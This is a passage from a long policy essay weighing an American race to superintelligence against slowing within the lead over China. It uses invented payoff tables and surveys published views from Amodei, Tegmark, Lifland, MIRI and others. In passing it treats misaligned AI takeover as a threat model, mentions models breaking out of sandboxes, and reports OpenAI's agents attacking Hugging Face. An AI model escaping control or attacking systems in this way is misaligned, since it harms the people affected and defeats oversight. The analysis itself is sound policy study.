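But if doom is nearly certain, even a small chance of a halt is worth pursuing. Suppose a lasting worldwide halt is worth 0.9 on the scale, a little less than American control because people would wait longer for the benefits of AI. Suppose also that the United States gives up the race to seek a halt, and that China builds superintelligence alone if the attempt fails. For someone with an L of 0.5, racing is worth 0.045 under the 95% assumption and a failed attempt is worth 0.025. Seeking the halt is then better if its chance of success is more than about 2%, or about 4% if the halt is worth only 0.5.

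### Tegmark on the coalition of democracies

The physicist Max Tegmark made a related argument against a plan that Amodei supported in 2024. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperated. Tegmark objected that people are much closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition would be unable to control what it built, and both sides would lose regardless of who built it first.

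Tegmark also thinks that China and the United States would each hold back out of self-interest, even without a treaty. The American government would lose its own power if it let a company build an AI that nobody could control, and the Communist Party has at least as much to lose. Each country could impose binding safety standards on its own companies, and the two could press other countries to follow.

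This requires much less trust than a treaty does. The two governments need only believe that nobody can yet control the system in question, even if they put P(doom) below 90%. But each must believe this of its own engineers as well as its rival's. A government that trusted its own labs could approve their safety plans and carry on, and Tegmark's argument would give the other government no way to stop it.

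### Three changes to the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. AGI is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. At first they grant racers that AGI may come soon and that controlling it could let a country dominate all the others.

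On those assumptions, they say, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country is better off racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They then change the payoffs in three steps. Higher numbers are better for the country choosing, and only their order matters.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
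| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change rests on the claim that racing raises several catastrophic risks at once, including misaligned takeover. Someone could use an obedient AI to seize power, or a country losing the race could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could bring down one social system after another. Even if every AI did what its user wanted, competition could push people to hand over decisions until humans controlled little. Solving alignment would remove only the risk of misaligned takeover, and rejecting one of these scenarios gives little reason to reject the rest.

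An AI race could make nuclear war more likely, because a country that merely suspected its rival's AI could find its submarines and missile launchers might put its own weapons on a hair trigger. Treaties and legislation could reduce that danger, but faster AI research leaves less time to negotiate and pass them. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because learning that a model is dangerous helps little if the lab can't stop developing it.

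In the break-even comparison, these dangers add to the harm from racing. If racing in the first example adds 3 points of risk of a war as bad as a takeover, on top of its 5 points of misalignment risk, the break-even point rises from 17% to 27%. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm, a threshold far below extinction. If the war is a third as bad as a takeover, the break-even point rises only to 20%.

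The second change lowers the value of winning. The winner might need a very large lead in AI to dominate a rival. Spies could steal the leading model, and a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the data centers. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could create a large lead, but it would also reduce the chance that anyone stayed in control.

China would need an equally large lead to dominate the United States, so if this argument is right, falling behind is also less dangerous. If that halves the added risk of Chinese control to 15 points, and racing adds the less severe war, the break-even point rises to 40%. Leaders might still fight over dominance that neither country could achieve, because they only have to believe it is possible.

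The third change depends on having alternatives to racing, such as deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that countries threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving. And if data centers became too secure to hack, missiles would be the only way left to sabotage them. They leave open whether countries should try it. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more negative. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in a world of mutual sabotage, as in every other scenario it considers except a halt prepared in advance.

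The remaining option is cooperation. Countries could agree on limits, share safety research, inspect each other's projects and punish violations. In the table, this raises the value from 3 to 5 when neither country races. Each country then does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same, and by racing otherwise.

The argument depends on this step more than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge. They say that racing stops being the dominant strategy once the prize shrinks, but at that point racing still never does worse than holding back. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Only the benefits of cooperation give a country a reason to hold back, and with the final numbers it should do so if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

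A footnote offers another way out: extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival (that is, L may be well below 1), in which case a race between two countries could be worse than losing. A country with a low L might hold back even if its rival was certain to race, as long as holding back made AI takeover less likely.

### Creating the rival

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026), the same two philosophers and a third co-author warn that the United States could lose a race, start a war or lose control of AI.

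The danger of losing matters most for the break-even comparison. If an American sprint creates the rival it was meant to beat, as Mateusz also warned, racing might do little to reduce the risk of Chinese control, or even increase it. Slowing down would then be better for limiting both Chinese control and misaligned AI.

Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is decent evidence about public policy, but weaker evidence about what a secret program might be doing or how quickly China could start one.

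Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to attack a nuclear power over it, though their disbelief may also make them careless about losing control of AI. An attack could become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict between the United States and China to begin.

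They reply to Aschenbrenner that a healthy American lead would help only if China didn't attack first, the United States could then force China to accept safety rules, and the US government cared enough about alignment to want those rules. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

Still, they don't go as far as MIRI. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a ban hard to sustain. They have more hope for joint safety research, and for giving away what one country learns about alignment. No country would benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want Soviet weapons going off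 by accident.

### Would China cooperate?

Supporters of racing can agree that mutual restraint would be best but argue that it isn't achievable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't really answer this objection. They decline to estimate how likely cooperation is, and they take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and they point out that enemies cooperated during the Cold War. Aschenbrenner doubted that this precedent applies to AI because he thought cheating would bring a far greater advantage than it did then.

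In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a close contest makes a deal more attractive. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the race. They suggest a joint American and Chinese lab at the frontier of AI, so that neither country has to fear a sudden breakthrough by the other.

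In the same example, this argument fails if one runner has a huge lead, because that runner has little reason to stop. The precedent cited for monitoring is also mixed. The United States and Russia verified each other's nuclear arsenals under the New START treaty, but the arrangement broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

By October 2026, Salib had concluded that persuasion wouldn't be enough. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This supports part of the racers' reply, since Salib doesn't expect China to hold back just because the United States offers to, but it doesn't show that a deal is impossible.

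Doubts about China weaken the moderate case much more than MIRI's. In the first example, with an L of 0.5, racing is worth 0.75 and slowing alone is worth 0.65. If a lasting halt is worth 0.9, the United States should give up the race to seek one only if the chance of success is above 40%, compared with about 2% when doom is nearly certain. If the halt is worth only 0.5, no chance of success is high enough. But if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about the prize, and racing adds the less severe war, a failed attempt loses much less, and the required chance for a halt worth 0.9 drops from 40% to about 9%.

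These figures assume that the United States can't return to the race if China refuses. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes people who want companies and countries to stop unilaterally but have no plan for what happens if others keep racing. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replies that a lab can stop training more advanced models, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. The lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were pausing, which Irving admits companies are not used to doing. But if the United States paused this way and China refused, the United States would lose only as much of its lead as China gained during the pause.

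## The case for slowing only as far as the lead allows

Dario Amodei wants American labs to slow down because he fears misaligned AI, but only as far as their lead over China allows because he also fears Chinese-controlled superintelligence. His two essays on "pacing the frontier" are the best-known case for this position.

### Three steps and a limit

The plan has three steps, and Anthropic could take the first on its own. In that step, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic would have no editorial control over what they published, apart from redactions for reasons such as security. Amodei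 considers this the key step because without it nobody could verify that a company had slowed down as promised.

The next step is coordination among democracies. The same rules would cover every American frontier lab, so a careful company wouldn't lose ground to a careless one. Some of this coordination needs government help, including an antitrust waiver. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers "checkpoints" based on what a model can do. For example, a model that could break out of common sandboxes (the sealed environments where developers test AI) would need certified alignment properties before release. He thinks companies could game limits on computing power, or on their use of AI in their own research, more easily than these checkpoints.

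The last step is an agreement with China, which Amodei considers less likely the more it demands. He thinks a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is feasible, but that testing models before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arms, is barely possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

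Without such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei, whom Bauschard quotes, agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and says that the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, he says, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this view, slowing by more than the lead makes Chinese control more likely and also undoes some of the reduction in the risk of AI takeover.

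Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as long as possible. He would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and crack down on smuggling, remote access to American chips, theft of models, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In his plan, export controls help make the slowdown possible by extending the lead.

### Which weight moved

Amodei used to be much more skeptical of slowing down. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that there was a decent chance much more significant action would eventually be warranted, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*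 that Amodei thought at that time that slowing or stopping was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on.

Anthropic wrote in a policy paper in May that democracies must lead in developing AI. The following month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and gradually attract other countries by offering benefits to members. This resembles the plan Tegmark criticized in 2024. Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like a medieval army of swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He already wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, as it can ground unsafe aircraft, but he left more aggressive measures for later, and three months after that he called for a slowdown.

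Amodei's fear of China hardly changed. Both reasons he gives for changing his mind are about misalignment: AI has begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He now thinks he has the kind of evidence he found lacking in January.

Greater danger doesn't by itself favor slowing down, but Amodei also raised his estimate of what extra time is worth. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers now have plenty to study in today's models. In the break-even comparison, this raises his estimate of the misalignment risk that racing adds.

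He also changed which policy he compared with racing. In January he rejected a slowdown that China would ignore. The slowdown he proposed in September is short enough to keep China from moving ahead, so it should add much less risk of Chinese control. Nothing in these essays suggests that his relative loss, L, has changed, and a reader could accept his September position without a better opinion of the Chinese Communist Party.

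### Why he still opposes a pause

In November, Amodei said he rejects a fixed probability of disaster because whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also uses this to justify building AI at Anthropic, arguing that a successful company that takes precautions can push its rivals to copy them, for instance when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for its safety practices.

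Denying that the risk is fixed is not an argument against a pause, since a pause could also change the risk. Amodei's actual reasons against one are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, it would stop building AI.

Amodei's point about authoritarian states counts against a pause by democracies alone, but not against one that China joined and kept to. His case therefore depends largely on his belief that companies can build AI safely in the time available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disagrees with it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that getting the risk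 very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, even if AI helped with the safety research. If Lifland is right, slowing within the lead is still better than racing, but it may leave a large risk of takeover.

### Why the policy looks safe under both fears

The first example compared racing with a slowdown that let China catch up or pull ahead. Slowing only as far as the lead allows is a third option. Suppose it lowers the risk of AI takeover by 3 percentage points, less than the longer slowdown does, and raises the risk of Chinese control by only 2. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

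| | Race | Slow within the lead | Slow well past the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Chinese control | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| American control | 70% | 71% | 45% |
| Value if L = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Value if L = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Value if L = 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Racing is better than slowing within the lead only for someone who thinks Chinese control is more than 1.5 times as bad as a takeover (0.03 / 0.02). Slowing well past the lead cuts takeover risk by another 2 points but adds 28 points of risk of Chinese control, so it is best only for someone whose L is below about 0.07. Everyone in between should slow within the lead (the middle column). That includes the people with L values of 0.1 and 0.5, who disagreed when racing and the long slowdown were the only options.

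This result depends heavily on the estimate that slowing adds only 2 points to the risk of Chinese control. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the United States overestimates its lead, and that in that case the same slowdown lets China pull ahead and raises the chance of Chinese control to 40%. The average risk of Chinese control then rises from 12% to 19%. Slowing adds 9 points instead of 2, the break-even point falls to 33%, and racing is again the better choice for the person with an L of 0.5.

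There are some reasons to think that caution would reduce the American lead only slightly. In November 2025, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%. But that estimate predates a plan whose whole purpose is to slow development. The newsletter article *America First* suggests that slowing American labs might also slow open models elsewhere, which may owe part of their progress to American ones. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down. The article acknowledges that this is speculation. It also suggests that labs could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to make progress internally. This would protect the lead but do little about AI that improves itself inside a lab.

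### Fourteen days

Anthropic's own steps have been very small so far. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. A new model is normally put to work on its successor right away. He called the wait an experiment and a first small step. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency lengthen it substantially.

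Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied by January. Earlier in November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the loop that the 14-day wait interrupts already has a large effect.

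Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. The six-week delay in pretraining would gain only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. These are median estimates, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

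The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he multiplies 14 days by six further generations of models and gets 84 days of extra time, assuming no progress during the waits. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

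If only Anthropic waits, neither risk changes much. The lead belongs to the best American projects, so it barely shrinks if OpenAI continues at full speed, but OpenAI could still build the system that escapes. The proposed law would affect both risks more. If the lead were six months, a delay of two to five months would use up between a third and five-sixths of it. The 14-day wait is therefore hard to describe as a serious concession to China, but the law could become one if the lead is short.

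A slowdown that depends on the lead also needs somebody trustworthy to check that labs are keeping to it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators can do this. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government makes them. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He also thinks the plan suits Anthropic, which was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares.

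Amodei agrees that the government should require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he made this one of his five principles for legislation. Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). But until a law passes, the evaluators need the consent of the companies they check, and Karpf's worry is a good reason not to make a national slowdown depend on them.

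### A lead in what?

Bauschard asks what it would mean for China to lead, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had better robots, more factories using AI, or stronger cyberdefenses. He thinks a gap matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, and when it lasts beyond the next model release.

This makes it hard to apply a rule that the United States should slow down by the amount of its lead. The most relevant lead is probably in AI's ability to do AI research, because that most influences who builds superintelligence first. But Amodei's military fear is about drones, which also need minerals, factories and trained units. If China were stronger in those, it might be able to threaten democracies with models slightly worse than America's. The United States would then have to keep part of its lead in reserve, and could slow down by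 less. Bauschard brings up factories to argue that a Chinese lead in models matters less than people think, but on Amodei's view the same point could leave less time for slowing down.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet he seems to assume that Chinese AI will stay an obedient tool of the state. I think this criticism is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and he discusses an obedient Chinese AI only for the case where they avoid those risks.

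The weaker part of that passage is the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei describes the attack by OpenAI's agents and says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If Chinese labs are no more careless than American ones, a Chinese lead doesn't make AI takeover more likely, and only the danger of military domination remains. That danger would still be a reason not to fall behind, but a weaker one for anyone whose L is low.

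A long lead also has dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei wants the longest possible lead so that he has time to slow down, but China can see the lead and has no guarantee of how the United States will use it.

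### A gift to China, or containment?

American and Chinese critics have attacked the plan for opposite reasons. Leavy calls it a gift to China. This is a weak objection to the limit itself, because the limit exists to keep China from moving ahead. It is a stronger objection to the checkpoints, which could leave more of the market for open-weight models to Chinese companies. That might reduce American influence in developing countries without bringing China much closer to superintelligence.

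The Chinese experts Qi quotes see this as containment. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, calls talk of runaway AI a cover for the interests of capital. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade research academy, says Americans assume that other countries would do to them what they would do to others. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI.

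State media have an obvious interest in this interpretation, and the interpretation doesn't show that Amodei's fear of misalignment is insincere. But his plan is meant to hold China back, and he says so openly. In November, Amodei again asked the United States to seek safety agreements with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that he supports three bills on chips and answers worries about China partly by pointing to other ways of restraining it.

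The export controls make it harder to get China to agree to the last step of the plan, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. China would have to accept being behind the United States while the United States tried to widen the gap. Salib expects China to refuse such a deal, and would use American pressure to get a mutual one, so that China would have something to gain by agreeing. If Amodei's controls stayed in place whatever China did, China would have less reason to agree.

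### When the lead runs out

Qi reports that Amodei told CBS the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Under his rule, democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as their lead allows. Once China has caught up, they can't slow any further alone, no matter how dangerous the next model looks. But Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If that happened just as China drew level, Anthropic would be committed to stopping even though Amodei's rule would require the country to keep going.

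The United States can also use each month of its lead only once, unless it gains the month back. Aschenbrenner wanted to save the lead for the most dangerous part of the transition. Amodei thinks that part has begun, and calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". If he is a year early, the country could have less of its lead left when the most dangerous part begins. The last months are the riskiest to use, because a small error in measuring the lead could then put China ahead. A cautious government would therefore stop slowing down well before the lead reached zero.

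Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's main policy, but Lifland would first risk part of the lead to get a deal. If the talks failed, less of the lead would remain for alignment research.

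If there is no deal and no lead, the middle column of the table no longer applies. The person with an L of 0.5 should race, and the person with an L of 0.1 should slow down anyway. An agreement with China would be the only way to satisfy both. Goldstein and Salib's footrace suggests that an agreement might also be easier to reach by then, since two level runners both have a reason to call off the race.

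## Which probabilities the advocates publish

The break-even formula requires three estimates: how much racing adds to the risk of misaligned takeover, how much slowing adds to the risk of Chinese control, and how bad Chinese control would be compared with a takeover. The best-known advocates rarely offer any of them. Some have published a P(doom), which is not one of these estimates, and many have said only which danger worries them more.

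### What the advocates have said

Most of the figures for company leaders are second-hand. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. It also quotes less precise remarks by Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, both of whom dislike the idea of a P(doom). *China derangement syndrome*, an essay about why people want America to win, quotes Altman on authoritarian AI and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on China. Kokotajlo described his current policy in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026.

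The table covers only prominent statements by these people. A dash means those statements contain no estimate, though the person may have given one elsewhere.

| Advocate | Policy | Misaligned takeover | Chinese-controlled superintelligence | Relative badness | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Race, then use the lead for safety | No number; failure could easily be catastrophic | — | No number; liberty would not survive Xi getting there first | *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 |
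| Donald Trump | Race, with some guardrails | No number; warnings are exaggerated | — | No number; "whoever wins AI, wins" | Duster, September 2026 |
| Scott Bessent | Race; labs may slow down if they wish | — | — | No number; "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away | Breitbart event, September 2026 |
| Marc Andreessen | Win the race for AI superiority | — | — | No number; a "much darker" vision | *China derangement syndrome*, undated |
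| Hunter Ash | Keep racing | A threshold of well over 50%, but no estimate | — | No number; the loser is "absolutely screwed" | *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Slow within the lead | 10% or more | — | No number; a Chinese lead would be a grave danger | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026; figure from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Agreed with Amodei | 10% or more | — | — | Smith, September 2026; figure from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2026 |
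| Sam Altman | Agreed with Amodei | "Not zero" | — | No number; authoritarians would use AI to expand their power | *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2026; *China derangement syndrome*, undated |
| Demis Hassabis | Agreed with Amodei | "Definitely non-zero" | — | — | Smith, September 2026; remark from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | None in his post | Over 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade | — | — | Smith, September 2026 |
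| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Worldwide ban | Over 90% for extinction without an aggressive policy response, according to MIRI's research leadership | — | — | MIRI's *The Problem*, undated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | US–China agreement to slow down | — | — | — | 80,000 Hours, July 2026 |

No statement in the table gives a probability of Chinese-controlled superintelligence or compares, on any scale, how bad that outcome would be with how bad an AI takeover would be. Every row therefore fits the second part of a common complaint, that everyone in this debate has a P(doom) and nobody has an equivalent number for China.

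The first part fits less well, because only four of the twelve rows have a numerical estimate of doom, and none of these belongs to someone in the race camp. The racers don't give a number for either danger. Twelve rows are too few to prove much about the whole debate, and one interview could fill several of the gaps. But the pattern suggests that it is mainly people who worry about misalignment who give probabilities, and that even they do so for only one of the two dangers.

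All four figures are also minimums, at least as these sources report them. "10% or more" could mean 11% or 60%.

The verbal statements about China are even harder to use. Someone with an L of 0.4 and someone with an L of 2 might both say, like Bessent, that nothing else would matter, but if the break-even point is 50%, they should choose opposite policies.

### The partial exceptions

The closest thing to a published weight for Chinese control is a comment in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The commenter attributed roughly two fifths of the badness of a Chinese win to a higher risk of misaligned takeover and three fifths to a worse far future if no takeover happened.

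We can't calculate L from this split without knowing the total harm. Suppose a Chinese win would raise the chance of takeover from 40% to 50%. Those 10 points are two fifths of the harm, so the worse future accounts for the other three fifths, or 15 points. That loss occurs only in the half of cases where humans keep control, so L is 0.15 / 0.50, or 0.3. If a Chinese win instead raised the risk by 2 points, from 48% to 50%, the same split would make L 0.06. Someone who held either view could have written the comment, even though the first value of L is five times the second.

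The commenter added that China is more likely to win if the contest is close, and that a close contest probably means more racing and more takeover risk whoever wins. This makes the two fifths harder to interpret, because some of the extra risk may come from the closeness of the race rather than from a Chinese win. The comment also compares a Chinese win with an American win, whereas the break-even formula compares two American policies, each of which could end with either country winning.

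Other participants doubted that people have settled weights. One thought most people who fear a Chinese win worry about a less valuable future. Another had heard the same person give takeover risk as the main reason once and Chinese values another time, and suspected that people pick whichever reason will persuade their listener. A third, who favored an American lead mostly because it would leave more time for safety, said this ranking might change within six months.

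Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, argues that deterrence can't work for AGI "unless your P(doom) is well north of 50%". He was answering people who compare an agreement on AI to nuclear arms control. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it doesn't fire because its enemy would fire back. Ash argues that building AGI and using it as a weapon are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats. In his view, the country that kept the agreement loses if the rival secretly builds AGI and aligns it well enough.

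Ash is one of the few advocates of racing to say what P(doom) would change the argument, which is more useful than saying that the risk is exaggerated. But he doesn't estimate the risk himself in that passage, or say how likely a rival would be to cheat. His threshold also depends on how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that it could be far lower than 50%. Ash also thinks that any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. If he is right, a high P(doom) would make both countries want an agreement, but they couldn't rely on one.

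The LessWrong discussion also contains a risk estimate that depends on what developers do. It attributes to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, the view that a developer could have a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover by using 5% more resources than short-term commercial interest would justify. The remaining risk would be perhaps 50%. This estimate is closer to what the formula needs than most P(doom) figures because it is tied to a stated level of effort, but it covers only that level. Someone in the thread asked how much effort would reduce the risk to 25%, 10% or 1%, and answers would help much more in deciding whether to slow down.

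Even people who write at length about Chinese rule tend not to give a number. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* expects such a future to have fairly high average welfare but to miss "most possible value". That doesn't necessarily put L above 0.5, because the essay compares Chinese rule with an excellent future, and an American-controlled future could also fall well short of excellent. A commenter on the essay was torn but said they might slightly prefer Chinese dominance, which would make L slightly negative.

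### Why a P(doom) can't go straight into the formula

A P(doom) is a level of risk, while the formula uses the change in risk that slowing would bring. A level can still cap that change. If someone puts the takeover risk under racing at exactly 10%, slowing can reduce it by at most 10 points. If they also think slowing would add 30 points of risk of Chinese control, their break-even point is at most 33%. The four published figures are all minimums, so they don't provide such a cap.

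Most of these figures also leave out which policy they assume. Suppose two people both publish a P(doom) of 15%. One thinks the risk is 20% if the United States races and 10% if it slows, and considers each policy equally likely. The other thinks the risk is 15% either way. If slowing adds 30 points of risk of Chinese control, the first person's break-even point is 33% and the second's is zero, even though they published the same number.

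MIRI's figure is better in this respect because it applies to a world without an aggressive policy response. But the response MIRI has in mind is a worldwide halt, so the figure doesn't show how much a six-month American slowdown would achieve.

Definitions also differ. Hubinger's and MIRI's figures are for extinction. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses P(doom) for the chance that the winner of the race loses control of its AI, which some people might survive. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 30% chance of happening, and that a third of takeovers would kill everyone, could give a P(doom) of either 30% or 10%. If slowing halved the risk, it would remove 15 points from the chance of takeover and 5 from the chance of extinction. With the usual 30 points on the other side, the break-even point is 50% using takeover and 17% using extinction. The 50% figure is the right one for our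 formula, which counts takeovers that leave survivors.

A broad definition can cause the opposite mistake of counting a danger twice. Many people who study existential risk consider a permanent dictatorship an existential catastrophe. If their P(doom) already includes a dictator who uses AI to rule forever, a separate risk of Chinese control partly overlaps with it, and the two can't simply be added.

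In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that can race toward superintelligence or pause. To turn published risk levels into a difference between these choices, they set the risk of catastrophe at 15% for racing and zero for pausing. In a footnote, they base the 15% on expert surveys. They note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but argue that the risk of other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, is significantly higher. They cite the large share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of such disasters, and an earlier survey that put the combined risk of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes at 31%.

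Fifteen percent is a reasonable number to try in a model, but the surveys don't establish it. The share of researchers who see at least a 10% risk isn't a probability of disaster, and an outcome can be bad but far less bad than extinction. The assumption that pausing removes all the risk matters even more, because it means a pause lowers the risk by the full 15 percentage points. If a pause removed only a third of the risk, the reduction would be 5 points, and the break-even point in our example would fall from 50% to 17%.

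Their model does at least leave room for the missing comparison between losing the race and losing control. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −C. W is the size of the winner's advantage and C is the cost of catastrophe. On our scale, that makes the relative loss:

L = W / (1 + C)

If the winner takes everything and catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, W and C are both 1 and L is 0.5. If catastrophe is instead nine times as bad, L is 0.1. Roussel and colleagues try different values of W and ask how high C must be before each country would rather pause. This shows which values matter, but readers still have to supply their own.

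### What researchers and forecasters think

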